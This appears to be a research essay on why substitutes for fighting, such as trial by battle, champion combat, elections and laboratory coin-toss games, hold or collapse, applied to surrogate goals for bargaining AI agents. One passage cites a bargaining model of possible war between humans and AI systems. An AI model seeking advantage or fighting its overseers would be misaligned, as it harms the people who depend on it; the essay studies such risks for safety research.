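# Why substitutes for fighting hold or collapse, and what this implies for surrogate goals in AI agents

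## Substitutes for fighting and the idea of a surrogate goal

A conflict substitute is a procedure, or a form of fighting, that the parties to a dispute use in place of a more harmful conflict. Families have accepted money instead of avenging a death, gentlemen have fought duels by appointment, armies have sent out a few champions to fight while the rest stood back, and states have taken border disputes to arbitrators. Other animals do something similar. Red deer stags roar at each other, and often one leaves before any fight starts. Some of these practices lasted for centuries, while others collapsed the first time the two sides disagreed about a result.

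Since 2016 a few researchers have worked on an idea similar to these practices, called a surrogate goal, for AI systems that bargain with each other. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that draws threats away from what the people behind the AI system care about, and it does not harm those people if someone thwarts it. The idea has almost no history, which is one reason to look at the human and animal cases.

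### Stake, full conflict and defection

The stake is whatever the parties dispute, such as land, status, money or a concession. Full conflict is the damaging fight that the substitute replaces. Either side can still resort to it, because a substitute seldom disarms anyone. A king who sends out a champion, for example, still has his army.

A party can defect at three points. It can refuse the substitute at the outset. It can agree and then break the rules during the procedure, for instance by slipping extra men onto the field. Or it can complete the procedure, lose, and reject the result.

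A story in Herodotus, the Greek historian of the fifth century BC, shows how the result of a contest can fail to settle a dispute. Around 550 BC Sparta and Argos both claimed a strip of land called Thyrea, and they agreed that three hundred men from each side would fight for it. The rest of both armies withdrew. Arieti's *The Battle of Champions* explains that this was to keep anyone from being tempted to help. By nightfall only two Argives and one Spartan were alive. The Argives thought they had won and ran home with the news. The Spartan, Othryades, stayed, stripped the enemy dead and carried the spoils to his camp. The next day Argos claimed victory because it had more survivors, and Sparta claimed it because its man had stayed on the battlefield. The armies then fought a full battle, which Sparta won after heavy losses.

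*Reconfiguring the Past*, a study of Herodotus's narrative patterns, points out that he uses the same Greek word, *eris*, for the quarrel over the land and the quarrel over who had won. Each side could sincerely believe that it had won, so it is hard to say which one defected. The historian Hans van Wees, quoted in Brouwers's *The Battle of the Champions*, blames the lack of any agreed rule for determining the winner. A substitute that fails also adds its own losses to those of the full conflict. If the story is true, 597 of the 600 champions died on the first day, and the battle that their deaths should have prevented took place anyway.

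### Eight kinds of precedent

Conflict substitutes have turned up in very different settings, with very different people (or nobody) watching over them.

| Substitute | What it replaced | What it decided | Who watched over it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation for killings | Revenge by the victim's kin | The price at which the kin gave up revenge | Both kin groups, local assemblies, later courts and kings |
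| Trial by battle | Private force over land or a grave accusation | Who held the land, or whether the accused was guilty | Judges |
| Champion combat | A battle between armies | Who got the territory, or who won the war | The two armies, or nobody |
| Duels of honour | Brawls, ambushes and feuds | Whether each man kept his standing | Seconds, the companions whom each duellist brought |
| Restrained tribal war | Raids and massacres | Which side was stronger, and sometimes whether the quarrel went on | Allies and elders on both sides |
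| Animal displays | Fights that risk serious injury | Access to mates, food or territory | Nobody |
| Arbitration | War or reprisals between states | Borders, damages and similar claims | An arbitrator whom both sides accepted |
| Symbolic retaliation | A damaging counter-attack | Usually nothing about the underlying dispute | Each side's own public, and other governments |

Trial by battle, champion combat and the duel were separate institutions, though all three were armed fights under rules. *Trial by Battle* (Leeson, 2011) describes trial by battle as England's main procedure for deciding who owned disputed land from the Norman Conquest until 1179. The claimant and the holder of the land each put forward a champion, in practice often a hired one. Judges presided over the fight and awarded the land to the side whose champion won. The Library of Congress (2018) adds that such a fight could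 also settle formal accusations of serious crime and cases of debt. The law allowed battle only when the stakes were large enough, but accounts of the threshold differ. The Library of Congress cites the legal treatise *Leges Henrici Primi*, which sets it at ten shillings, while Leeson gives 50 pence, less than half as much.

Neither duels of honour nor champion combat had a judge. Allen and Reed (2006), in *The Duel of Honor*, describe duels as a mostly aristocratic practice that ran from about 1500 to 1900, under strict codes, in private and against the law, often over trivial incidents. Leeson calls champion combat "a diplomatic procedure for reducing war's cost" and treats it as unrelated to judicial combat. The three practices are useful for comparing what keeps substitutes in place, because much the same sort of fight was backed by a court in judicial combat, only by custom and companions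 in duels of honour, and only by the two armies in champion combat.

Sport is rarely a conflict substitute, because a match usually doesn't decide anything the two sides would otherwise fight over. Arieti describes sport as a closed system whose outcome does not, or should not, matter in life outside it. Losers may be annoyed, but they have no land to win back. A football match for possession of a valley would be a conflict substitute, and its losers would have the same reason to reject the result as the Argives had.

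Arieti then argues that champion combat fails because war matters too much to be kept within the rules of a game. That conclusion seems hasty, since land mattered a great deal to a twelfth-century landholder, and trial by battle still decided who got it for more than a hundred years. An important stake gives the loser a motive to defect, but whether he acts on it also depends on what would happen to him if he did, and in England he would have faced a court.

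### Substitute contests and substitute threats

In a substitute contest, the result decides who gets the stake. The loser does not get the land, mate or border province but keeps whatever means of fighting he had, so the arrangement lasts only if he accepts the result. Trial by battle, champion combat, arbitration and most animal displays work this way. Compensation for killings involves no ordinary contest, but it has the same weakness, because the victim's kin must accept the payment as final and the killer's kin must pay it.

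A substitute threat changes only the harm that one party does if bargaining fails. The parties still bargain over the same stake, as they would have anyway. The closest human case is symbolic retaliation. A government that has promised to answer an attack may bomb an empty airfield. This keeps its promise while killing few people or none, and it leaves the dispute where it was, so neither side has to accept a verdict. The difficulty arises earlier, when the threatener chooses what to threaten. It has no reason to use a harmless threat unless that threat would influence the target as much as a harmful one.

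Some practices do both. A duel settled whether a man kept his standing, and it also limited what two insulted men did to each other; Allen and Reed note that duels became less lethal over time. Restrained tribal war also does both. The distinction still matters because evidence about how losers come to accept results applies directly to contests and only indirectly to threats.

### Alice, Bob and the hundred dollars

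Surrogate goals are substitute threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) explains them with a small commercial dispute. Bob, a business owner, is the principal, the person with an interest at stake. He has handed some of his decisions to an AI agent, his delegate, which bargains for him. Alice wants Bob out of the local market and threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements about his business unless he leaves. This is the default threat, a threat against something Bob really cares about. If the agent gives in, Bob loses the market. If it refuses and Alice carries out her threat, she wastes $100 and Bob's business suffers.

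Now suppose Bob has told his agent to care about Alice burning $100 as much as he would care about her spending $100 on advertisements against him. Alice can then make a surrogate threat to burn $100 unless Bob leaves the market. If the agent gives in, she gets what she wanted, as before. If it refuses, she burns the money and loses the same $100 she would have spent on advertisements, but Bob's business is unharmed.

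Alice's prospects have not changed, whereas the more familiar defence of committing never to give in to threats would make her worse off. Bob also does not have to work out how strong her position is, as he would if he tried to buy her off with a fixed sum.

The drawback is that Bob's agent will sometimes surrender the market to stop Alice from burning her own money, even though burning it would not have hurt Bob. This looks absurd, but the scheme depends on it, because Alice would go back to the advertisements if the agent did not care about the burning. She also has to believe that the agent cares, so Bob needs some way to make its new goal credible to her.

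### Where the idea came from

Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in 2016, in unpublished work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that tries to prevent catastrophic conflict between powerful AI systems. *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, the center's page listing research on the subject, records this history and notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, independently considered a similar idea.

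Baumann (2017) introduced the term and gave the first public account of the idea in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, a blog post that credits Oesterheld with the idea. Baumann imagines a woman who wants money but cares even more about staying alive, so extortionists can threaten to kill her unless she pays. She gives herself a strong new aversion to the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. An extortionist now threatens to build the sphere instead of killing her. Baumann acknowledges that she may well pay, since the technique doesn't stop extortion from succeeding and only prevents the disaster that follows when it fails. The object is deliberately odd because platinum spheres of that size practically never occur, so the aversion doesn't interfere with anything else she wants to do.

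Baumann thought people would find it hard to rewrite their own goals like this, and that the method suited AI systems better. In a footnote to the post, Baumann suggests that people's fury at the burning of a flag or a holy book might work as a surrogate goal for the success of their country or religion, but calls this debatable and says it is presumably not a conscious decision.

Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer later formalised the idea under the broader name of safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). An SPI is a change to the way the parties play a game that leaves each of them at least as well off, however they would have played it originally. DiGiovanni gives two key examples in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, the Center on Long-Term Risk's plan for 2026. One is a version of the surrogate goal in which the agent cares *slightly more* about the new goal than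 about the original one. The extra weight gives Alice a reason to switch; with equal weights, as Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge, she might still threaten the advertisements. The other is simulated conflict, in which the parties bargain as before but, if they fail to agree, honour the outcome of a simulated war instead of waging a real one. Simulated conflict is a substitute contest whose loser has to accept the result.

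In the same agenda, DiGiovanni plans a pitch to AI companies that would cite single combat and "counting coup" as historical precedents for SPIs, and promises to discuss "important disanalogies". In counting coup, warriors of the Plains peoples of North America won honour by touching an enemy and getting away. Single combat clearly resembles simulated conflict. Counting coup is perhaps closer to the surrogate goal, since a touch stands in for a wound, but the analogy is loose because the warrior wanted the honour of the touch for its own sake, whereas Alice has no wish to burn $100.

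### What the historical record can show

The surviving record is a poor sample of the substitutes for fighting that people have tried. Courts that sat for generations left documents, so Leeson can quote the pleadings in a land case of 1198, including the names of the two champions, Utling and Hugh of Floketon. An offer of single combat that the other side dismissed, or a ritual that two villages tried once and dropped, probably left no record. The practices that historians can study are therefore disproportionately those that worked for a long time, and anyone who counted them would overestimate a new one's chances of working.

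For champion combat the bias may run the other way, towards combats that failed to settle the war. Brouwers describes Thyrea as one of the few known instances and thinks it impossible to know whether anyone fought it at all. Cooper and Cooper, in *Combat of Champions*, also allow that Herodotus may have been telling a tall story, which he used to explain why Argives wore their hair short and Spartans wore theirs long. A combat after which the losers quietly went home would have made a duller story, less likely to be repeated unless somebody gained by it. The men of Tegea gained by repeating one about their ancestor Echemus, who had killed the invader Hyllus in single combat, because they used it to claim a place of honour in the Greek battle line. Arieti retells that legend and mentions no return to war afterwards, which is hard to reconcile with the verdict in the same chapter that such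 combats are "doomed to failure". That verdict rests on a handful of stories, some of them epic or myth.

Peace after a substitute for fighting is also ambiguous evidence, because the loser may be honouring the result or may never have wanted to fight. In the 1198 case, Matthew, the son of William, claimed a wood and some other land at Ellenthorpe. Nobody knows whether he would have raised armed men over the land if there had been no trial by battle, and the same is true of most disputes that ended quietly. To credit the substitute with the peace, a historian needs some sign that the loser could have gone back to full conflict and had something to gain by it.

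It is easier to tell why a substitute for fighting collapsed than why one held. When Sparta and Argos went to war over the result at Thyrea, they left no doubt that full conflict was an option for them, and their quarrel over who had won suggests that the agreement lacked a clear rule for deciding the winner. A long peace alone doesn't show which condition kept it, or whether the parties would have fought without the substitute.

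## When the loser honours the result

Two sides about to fight over something could nearly always do better by tossing a coin for it, but the loser of the toss can still choose to fight. Political scientists who study why wars happen have worked out much of the reasoning behind this.

### Why a coin toss beats a war

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) treats war as a costly lottery in which each side has some chance of winning everything in dispute and both pay for the fight whoever wins. He imagines two players who bargain over $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each player, an expected $50 minus the $20 cost. Both do better with any split that gives each more than $30, so in whole dollars a player's share can be anything from $31 to $69. More generally, if side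 A would win with probability p, and war would cost A and B fractions a and b of the stake, both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between p − a and p + b.

Some stakes are hard to divide. The Franco-Prussian War began with a dispute over which prince should have the Spanish throne, and Fearon notes that alternating kings would have broken too many conventions to be workable at home. He accepts that an indivisible stake could in principle explain a war, but doubts that it often does, because rivals can usually add money to the deal, link the dispute to another one, or draw lots. He reports that Mafia dons have apparently avoided internal wars by using lotteries to share out construction contracts among families.

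*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) goes further and argues that indivisible stakes do not explain war at all. Suppose a territory must go whole to A or to B. War would give it to A with probability p and destroy a fraction d of its value, so A expects p(1 − d) from fighting and B expects (1 − p)(1 − d). If they draw lots with the same odds instead, A expects p and B expects 1 − p. Both expect more from the lottery than from war, however lopsided the odds and however complicated the fighting would have been, as long as fighting destroys some of the territory's value.

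States still fight over such territory because they may be unable to commit to accepting the result of the draw. Powell compares this with a contract dispute. Both parties will prefer arbitration to an expensive lawsuit if their chances are about the same in each, but arbitration is of little use to them if the loser can ignore the award or go to court anyway.

This is a commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from a deal but one would later gain by breaking it. In Fearon's example, a coin toss for $100 is worth $50 to each player beforehand, while war is worth $30. After the toss, the loser has nothing and can still get $30 by fighting. If he fights, the winner's $100 also falls to $30, and both end up where they would have been without the coin toss.

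### The honouring condition

A loser who accepts a result gets whatever it leaves him, L, and goes on enjoying the future value of the arrangement, F. If he returns to full conflict, he has a chance p of winning the stake V, pays a cost c, and may gain something extra, g, from surprise. With probability q, others recognise that he has broken the agreement. He then forfeits F, suffers sanctions S from third parties and loses standing worth R. If they do not recognise the breach, he keeps F and escapes both penalties. He does at least as well by accepting when

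L + F ≥ pV − c + g + (1 − q)F − q(S + R)

and moving the terms in F, S and R to the left gives the honouring condition:

**L + q(F + S + R) ≥ pV − c + g**

This inequality builds on Fearon and Powell's argument, though neither of them writes it. Its purpose is to compare duels, elections and simulated wars term by term. Nobody has measured those terms for a real dispute.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
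|---|---|---|
| L | What the loser keeps by accepting and would forfeit by fighting | A share of the land, or compensation |
| F | The future value of the arrangement to the loser | A fair chance at the next building contract |
| S | Sanctions by third parties | A court's penalty |
| R | Lost standing | Peers who no longer trust his word |
| q | The chance that others recognise a breach | Low if both sides can claim to have won |
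| p | The loser's chance in full conflict, as he sees it after the result | An even chance between equal armies |
| V | The stake | The disputed territory |
| c | The cost of fighting to whoever decides | Men, money and damage |
| g | The gain from surprise | An attack while the winner's army is marching home |

With Fearon's figures (V = 100, p = 0.5, c = 20 and g = 0), rejecting a lost coin toss is worth 30 to the loser. He keeps nothing if he accepts the result, so L is zero and only q(F + S + R) can deter him from rejecting it. If others are certain to recognise a breach, penalties and lost benefits worth 30 are enough. If the chance is even, they must be worth 60. A sincere quarrel over who won, like the one at Thyrea, lowers q and so weakens every sanction at once.

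The parties can also raise L by playing for less. Suppose each side keeps 30 whatever happens, and they toss only for the remaining 40. The winner ends up with 70 and the loser with 30, which is as much as he could expect from war, so nobody has to punish or remember anything. Each side still expects 50 before the toss. Where the stake can't be divided, money can serve the same purpose. Fearon mentions that the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and that President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain in 1898 to avoid a war over it.

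The cost c and the chance p both depend on who makes the decision. c counts only the costs that person bears, and a leader may enjoy the gains of a war while soldiers and taxpayers bear most of its costs. Fearon leaves this possibility out of his model, though he thinks it very important in practice. p is the decision-maker's own estimate of the chance of winning. If both of Fearon's players felt certain of victory, each would value war at $80, and no split of $100 could satisfy both. A loser that confident would stay at peace only if the left-hand side reached 80.

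Fearon argues that two fully rational sides with the same information should agree about their chances of winning. If they disagree and neither has made a mistake, each must know something the other does not, perhaps about its weapons or its allies. They cannot simply tell each other, because each has a reason to exaggerate to get a better deal. A contest that is hard to fake can help by revealing some of this information, whether or not it also decides who gets the stake.

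### Results that reveal strength

A coin toss gives the loser no information about how he would do in a real fight, so p doesn't change, but a test of strength may give him a good deal. Suppose that in the running example he now puts his chance of winning a real fight at only 0.3. Rejecting the result is then worth 0.3 × 100 − 20 = 10, so compensation of 10 satisfies the condition without sanctions, reputation or any future dealings. If his estimate falls to 0.2, rejecting is worth nothing and he will accept the result without compensation. The break-even point is p = c/V, so when c is large relative to V, even mildly bad news is enough to make him accept without compensation.

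A lottery whose odds match those of a war makes both sides willing to take part, but it doesn't reduce the loser's temptation to fight afterwards. Suppose one side would win the war four times in five, and war is worth 60 to it. It will refuse a fair coin toss worth 50 but accept a draw that gives it an 80 per cent chance. It will lose that draw one time in five, and rejecting the result will then still be worth 60, because its chances in a war haven't changed. The stronger side seldom loses an accurate test of strength, and when it does, it has some reason to think less of its chances.

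In *When Parity Promotes Peace*, Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields (2013) tested whether people would agree to settle a conflict by coin toss instead of fighting. They put 180 students into pairs that competed for a prize of 100 francs, the laboratory's currency. If both players agreed, a fair and binding coin toss decided who got the prize, but either player could insist on a fight. In a fight, each player spent francs that were not refunded, win or lose, and the chance of winning depended on the player's spending multiplied by their strength. The ratio of strengths was three to two in some pairs and four to one in others.

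In theory, the stronger player should agree to the coin only if the weaker one is at least about 41 per cent as strong. The stronger player could expect 36 francs from fighting in the nearly equal pairs and 64 in the unequal ones, compared with 50 from the coin. The model therefore predicted that nearly equal pairs would never fight and unequal pairs always would. In fact, nearly equal pairs fought 40 per cent of the time and unequal pairs 63 per cent. Weaker players nearly always chose the coin, and the stronger player usually forced the fights that occurred.

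The gap was in the predicted direction but much smaller than predicted. Part of the reason may be that mistakes can only raise a predicted rate of zero or lower a predicted rate of 100%. The stronger player also lost only 14 francs on average by choosing wrongly. Even so, a fair coin flip seems to suit mainly rivals who are fairly evenly matched, and a strong party that agrees to one gives up some of its advantage.

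Animal contests often end without serious injury, even though animals have no courts or signed agreements. The best-known case is the red deer of the Scottish island of Rum, which the zoologists Tim Clutton-Brock and Steve Albon studied in the 1970s. A stag that challenges the holder of a group of females usually begins by roaring, and the holder roars back. If neither gives way, the two may walk up and down side by side, and only then lock antlers. Either can leave at any stage. Roaring is tiring, and stags that can keep up a high rate also tend to be good fighters, so a weak stag can't easily bluff. The stag that leaves gets no compensation and fears no punishment, and on this account he leaves because p has fallen far enough.

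Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar turned this reasoning into a general model, the sequential assessment game. Each roar, push or blow gives both animals a noisy sample of their relative strength. Their estimates become more reliable as the samples add up, and an animal gives up when it is sufficiently sure that it is weaker. The model predicts short contests between very unequal rivals and long, escalated ones between near equals. The evidence seems at first to support this. Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields cite a review by the biologists Gareth Arnott and Robert Elwood for the finding that contests in many species are shorter when the rivals are more unequal.

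Arnott and Elwood warn against taking this pattern as proof that animals compare themselves with their opponents. If each animal ignored the other and persisted to its own limit, the contest would end when the weaker one reached its limit. The loser in a very unequal pair is likely to be especially weak, so the contest would be short, just as it would be if the two had sized each other up. To separate the explanations, researchers have to look at the winner's strength. A given loser should quit sooner against a stronger winner if losers assess their opponents, but the winner's strength should make little difference if losers assess only themselves.

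Many species seem to fit the second description, in which losers learn nothing about p and leave once they have put in all the effort they were willing to make. Red deer may be an exception, since stags on Rum roared faster when they heard faster recorded roaring. But an observer who sees only a stag's retreat cannot tell whether it was persuaded or exhausted. Animal contests show that losers can withdraw without enforcement, but they are weaker evidence that a display that takes little effort will change a loser's mind about a damaging fight.

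In the story of Thyrea, champion combat was a poor test in this respect. Such a close result would, if anything, have suggested to both cities that they were evenly matched, so neither had much reason to lower its estimate of p. The land was also an all-or-nothing prize.

### When the stake is also a source of power

So far V has been something the winner merely enjoys. But a mountain pass or a fortress also helps its owner win the next dispute, which makes defeat harder to accept.

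Powell explains the difficulty through a bargain between a rising side and a declining one. The declining side can fight now, while it is strong, and secure a share of all future benefits. To prevent this, the rising side can offer it all of today's benefits and a share of tomorrow's. But the rising side can't credibly promise to accept less later than it could then take by force. If today's benefits and the share of tomorrow's that it can credibly promise are together worth less than what the declining side can win by fighting now, the declining side fights, even though both sides know exactly how strong the other is and fighting leaves both worse off.

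In symbols, let M₁ and M₂ be what the rising and the declining side can each secure by fighting, B the present value of everything there is to divide, and δ the weight that both give to the next period compared with this one. Bargaining breaks down when

δM₁(t + 1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

The left side of Powell's condition measures how fast power is shifting, and the right side is the surplus the two opponents would share by staying at peace. For very patient states in a simple territorial dispute, the condition reduces to Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the rise in one state's chance of victory and d is the fraction of the value that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth of the value, a shift of more than 25 percentage points is enough to cause war.

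Power may shift for outside reasons, such as economic growth, but Powell shows that the same mechanism operates when conceding what is in dispute itself strengthens the opponent. His examples of such stakes are Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis and the Golan Heights in the 1967 war.

In the running example, suppose the disputed land is worth 100 in itself and losing it would also reduce what the loser gets in later disputes by 30. V is then 130 for him, and rejecting the result is worth 0.5 × 130 − 20 = 45, up from 30 when V was 100. F also shrinks, because he would face a stronger opponent in every later contest. Compensating him in instalments is a doubtful remedy, because he becomes less able to insist on payment as the winner grows stronger.

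The economists Michelle Garfinkel and Stergios Skaperdas conclude from a model of this kind that caring about the future can make people more likely to fight. Such people are usually expected to cooperate because they have more to lose from a breakdown, but they also have more to gain from fighting now if victory brings a lasting advantage. A long horizon raises F when the arrangement will give the loser fresh chances on equal terms, and it raises V when the first result gives the winner an advantage in all the later ones.

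In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the same bargaining model to a possible conflict between people and AI systems with roughly human-level power. He expects these bargains to be fragile because AI capabilities may grow quickly and in jumps, and proposes capping their growth as one remedy.

### Coin tosses that nobody enforces

The theory so far predicts that without compensation, sanctions, reputation or future dealings, the loser of a coin toss will fight. Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues (2013), in *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution*, set up almost exactly this situation in a laboratory with 198 students. The students stayed in the same pairs for 30 rounds and knew which round would be the last. In every round, each pair competed for an indivisible prize of 100 francs. A computer tossed a fair coin, and both players then chose whether to accept the result. If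 either refused, they fought by each spending any amount up to 100 francs, and each player's chance of winning equalled their share of the total spending.

Self-interested players in this contest should each spend 25 francs, for an expected gain of 25 each. In the honouring condition, p = 0.5, V = 100 and c = 25, so rejecting a lost toss is worth 25, while L and S are both zero. F should also be zero, because the players know which round is last. Whoever loses the toss in that round has no future to protect and will fight. Both players can foresee this, so honouring a lost toss in the round before earns nothing either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so losers should never accept the result.

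The researchers ran three versions. In the first, the computer always tossed the coin. In the second, the coin was tossed only if both players asked for it. In the third, both again had to ask, and each then paid a fee of 5 francs. The figures below leave out the first four rounds and the final one.

| | Toss imposed | Toss optional and free | Toss optional with a fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players asked for the toss | Not applicable | 71% | 26% |
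| Loser agreed to the result | 58% | 61% | 78% |
| Both agreed to the result | 54% | 58% | 76% |
| Rounds that ended without a fight | 54% | 41% | 20% |
| Average gain per player per round | 37.0 francs | 35.5 francs | 33.5 francs |

More than half of the losers accepted a result that gave them nothing and that nobody would enforce. Charging a fee raised acceptance to three quarters among the pairs who paid it, but only 26 per cent of pairs did. The version with the fee therefore kept the peace in only about 20 per cent of pairs, the lowest share of any version, even though its losers accepted the result most often. A designer who measures only how often users of a substitute for fighting honour the result will overrate an entry fee.

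Kimbrough and colleagues favour the explanation that the fee helped because paying it signalled good faith. A player who meant to reject a bad result had little reason to pay for a toss, so each player could take the other's payment as evidence that they would accept a loss. On this reading, the fee mostly separated players who already meant to honour the result from those who did not, and may not have changed anyone's mind. The researchers could not rule out two other explanations. Losers may have been reluctant to waste the 5 francs, or they may have feared an angry opponent, though there was no sign that winners spent more than losers in the fights that followed a rejected toss. The results do not support the idea that people respect a procedure more when they have chosen it, because losers who had chosen a free toss were not significantly more likely to accept it than losers who had one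 imposed on them.

Five pairs in the version with the fee never tossed the coin in the rounds counted. They fought every time but spent so little that each pair earned more than 90 francs a round, the most a pair could earn by paying for the toss and accepting the result. Among all those who fought, average spending was 18.6 francs in the version with the fee and 28.6 where the toss was imposed. The researchers guess that the fee gave some pairs a low figure to settle on.

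These results are encouraging, but the temptation was small. A hundred francs were worth one dollar, so a loser who honoured the result gave up an expected 25 cents. The players also met the same partner repeatedly. Reasoning backward from a known last round is hard, and people who don't follow it through may behave as if F were large. The researchers dropped the final round, where a loser most clearly has no future to protect, because behaviour changed near the end. They report that other cut-off points do not alter their conclusions.

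*Side-Payments and the Costs of Conflict* (Kimbrough and Sheremeta, 2013) gives some idea of what happens without a continuing relationship, because its players met a new partner every round. The experiment involved 104 students. In the versions with payments, one player offered the other a payment to stay out of a conflict over 60 francs. When acceptance was binding, 68 per cent of pairs avoided a fight, compared with only 14 per cent when it was not. The latter figure is far below the 54 per cent for the imposed coin toss, but the two experiments differ in too many ways for the gap to measure the value of a lasting relationship.

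The non-binding version also had a flaw that real compensation schemes can avoid. The recipient kept the payment even if he went on to fight, so it gave him no reason to choose peace and doesn't count as part of L. Kimbrough and Sheremeta point out that such an agreement would in effect become binding if the payment went back into the prize whenever a fight broke out. Compensation therefore works better as a deposit, or in instalments that stop after a breach, than as a lump sum in advance.

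The same experiment suggests that people demand more for peace than the payoffs justify. In the binding version, an offer of 15 francs should have been enough to prevent a fight. The average offer was 26.2 francs, but recipients rejected about a third of offers. Rejected offers averaged 23.3 francs, while the average gain from a fight in that version was only 3.5 because players who fought spent so heavily. Perhaps the recipients who refused enjoyed winning for its own sake. They may also have resented being bought off by someone chosen at random to make the offer.

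*Why Can't We Be Friends?*, a further experiment with non-binding payments, provides some evidence for the role of resentment. Participants who earned their roles were 44 per cent more likely to avoid conflict than those assigned roles at random. Those who had earned the right to make offers made larger ones, but they also spent more on fighting when an offer failed to bring peace, apparently out of spite. A loser's sense of what he deserves can therefore add to the L he requires, and the honouring condition has no separate term for it.

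### Elections

The political scientist Adam Przeworski has described democracy as a system in which parties lose elections. An election is a substitute for fighting over who governs, and the stakes are very high. The loser of a national election gives up control of taxes, police and army to people he may detest, even though he often has millions of supporters who could make trouble.

Przeworski argues that even if a coin toss decided who governed, the loser might prefer to wait for the next toss, since a revolt would put his future chances at risk. Voting also informs each side roughly how many people oppose it, and so something about its prospects in a civil war, which is why Przeworski likens it to flexing muscles. In the honouring condition, regular elections raise F and the vote count lowers the loser's p.

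An example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose a term in office is worth 100 and each later term is worth 90 per cent of the one before, so that holding office for ever is worth 1,000. A party that has just lost and expects an even chance at every later election values its future at 450, half of the 900 that all later terms are worth. Suppose it also has an even chance of winning a civil war, that the winner would rule for good, and that the war would destroy a fifth of the value of office. Fighting is then worth half of 800, or 400, so the party accepts defeat. If it comes to expect to win only four elections in ten, accepting defeat is worth 360, and it does better by fighting. But if it also concludes from the vote that its chance of winning a civil war is only four in ten, fighting is worth 320, and it accepts defeat again.

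A party that expects to lose every election is dangerous mainly if it could still win a war. Votes measure how many people support a party, which is only part of its military strength, so an unpopular party backed by the army learns little about its chances in a war from a bad result. Przeworski and several colleagues also found that democracies are much more likely to survive in rich countries. This fits the idea that losers there have more to lose from a fight, though rich countries differ from poor ones in many other ways.

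Political scientists' research on losers' consent looks at voters. *Losers' Consent*, by Christopher Anderson and four colleagues, compared surveys from many democracies and found that people who had voted for the losing side were generally less satisfied with how democracy worked than those who had voted for the winners. Other work by Anderson found a smaller gap in countries whose institutions share power, for instance through coalitions. Losers there keep some influence over policy, which is a form of L. But dissatisfaction is much milder than rebellion, and whether defeat leads to a crisis depends more on candidates and party leaders, whose incentives can be quite different from voters'.

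Donald Trump refused to accept his defeat in the 2020 American presidential election, and on 6 January 2021 a crowd of his supporters broke into the Capitol and interrupted the count of the electoral votes. On 8 January 2023 supporters of Jair Bolsonaro, the defeated president of Brazil, stormed the Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace in Brasília and called for the army to intervene. The winner still took office in the United States and stayed in office in Brazil.

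Neither defeated president needed to be able to win a civil war to have a motive for rejecting the result. A leader may lose little by refusing to concede, filing lawsuits and putting pressure on officials. In the election example, a 5 per cent chance of holding office for good is worth 50, and if the attempt itself loses him only 10, rejecting the result is worth 40. He also risks his future chances at the polls, worth 450, but he loses those only if the voters he needs regard what he has done as a breach. If he can persuade them that the other side stole the election, q is close to zero among them, and his standing with them may even rise. Leaving sanctions aside, he gains by trying whenever q is below about one in eleven.

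## Rules that both sides know and can check

A vague rule can protect a loser who breaks it as effectively as a lie about a stolen election does. Both lower q, the term in the honouring condition for the chance that others recognise a breach. A vague rule can also do damage before anyone has lost, because a party that is unsure how its opponent reads the rule may break it first.

### Why knowing the rule is not enough

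Thomas Schelling, an American economist who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy, imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But each may shoot because he fears the other is about to, and that fear grows if he thinks the other is afraid of him.

An army that would prefer a war without a certain weapon may still use it if it doubts that its opponent will hold back. Suppose, with invented payoffs, that two armies each get 50 if both hold back and 30 if both use the weapon. If only one uses it, that army gets 40 and the other gets 10. Neither has any reason to cheat an opponent it trusts, since 50 is more than 40. But if r is the chance that the other side will use the weapon, holding back is worth 50 − 40r on average and using it is worth 40 − 10r. An army should therefore hold back only if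 r is at most one in three.

Suppose army A understands the rule and wants to keep it, but thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that B never accepted it. A then uses the weapon. Or suppose A has no such doubt, but B wrongly believes that A has it. B expects A to strike and so strikes first, and if A can work out what B believes, A will strike too. The rule fails although both armies know it and prefer it to the alternative.

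Common knowledge removes these doubts, because each side knows the rule, knows that the other knows it, and so on. People usually get close enough to this through a public event, since nobody reasons through endless steps. An oath that both sides swear in each other's presence is better than two private promises because each side sees the other hear it.

### Schelling on poison gas

Enemies at war often can't negotiate, so Schelling asked which limits they could settle on without talking. His best-known example is poison gas. Armies could have used gas only against soldiers, for example, or only in defence, or only after a warning. Some of these limits might have suited both sides better than a complete ban. But each side would have had to guess which one the other had in mind, and a wrong first guess might have ruined the chance of any limit. A complete ban would have been much easier to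 guess. Schelling called such an option a focal point, one that stands out so plainly that each side expects the other to choose it.

A complete ban is also harder to erode than a limit of degree, such as "moderate use". Suppose an army gains 5 each time it uses a little more of some weapon, and would suffer a penalty of 40 if others recognised a breach. Under a limit of degree, each small increase might add only a one-in-twenty chance of recognition, which is an expected penalty of 2, so the army benefits from repeatedly going a little further. Under a complete ban, the first use raises the chance of recognition from almost nothing to near certainty, so the expected penalty is close to 40, far more than the gain of 5.

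The history of gas supports this only in part. In 1899 a number of states promised at The Hague not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. In April 1915 German troops near Ypres released chlorine from cylinders and let the wind carry it towards the French lines, and Germany's defenders could argue that the troops had fired no projectiles. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 closed that gap by banning the use of poisonous gas in war by any method. In the Second World War the German, British and American armies did not use gas against one another on the battlefield, though all three had large stocks. The United States had not ratified the protocol, which suggests that the limit did not depend on a legal obligation.

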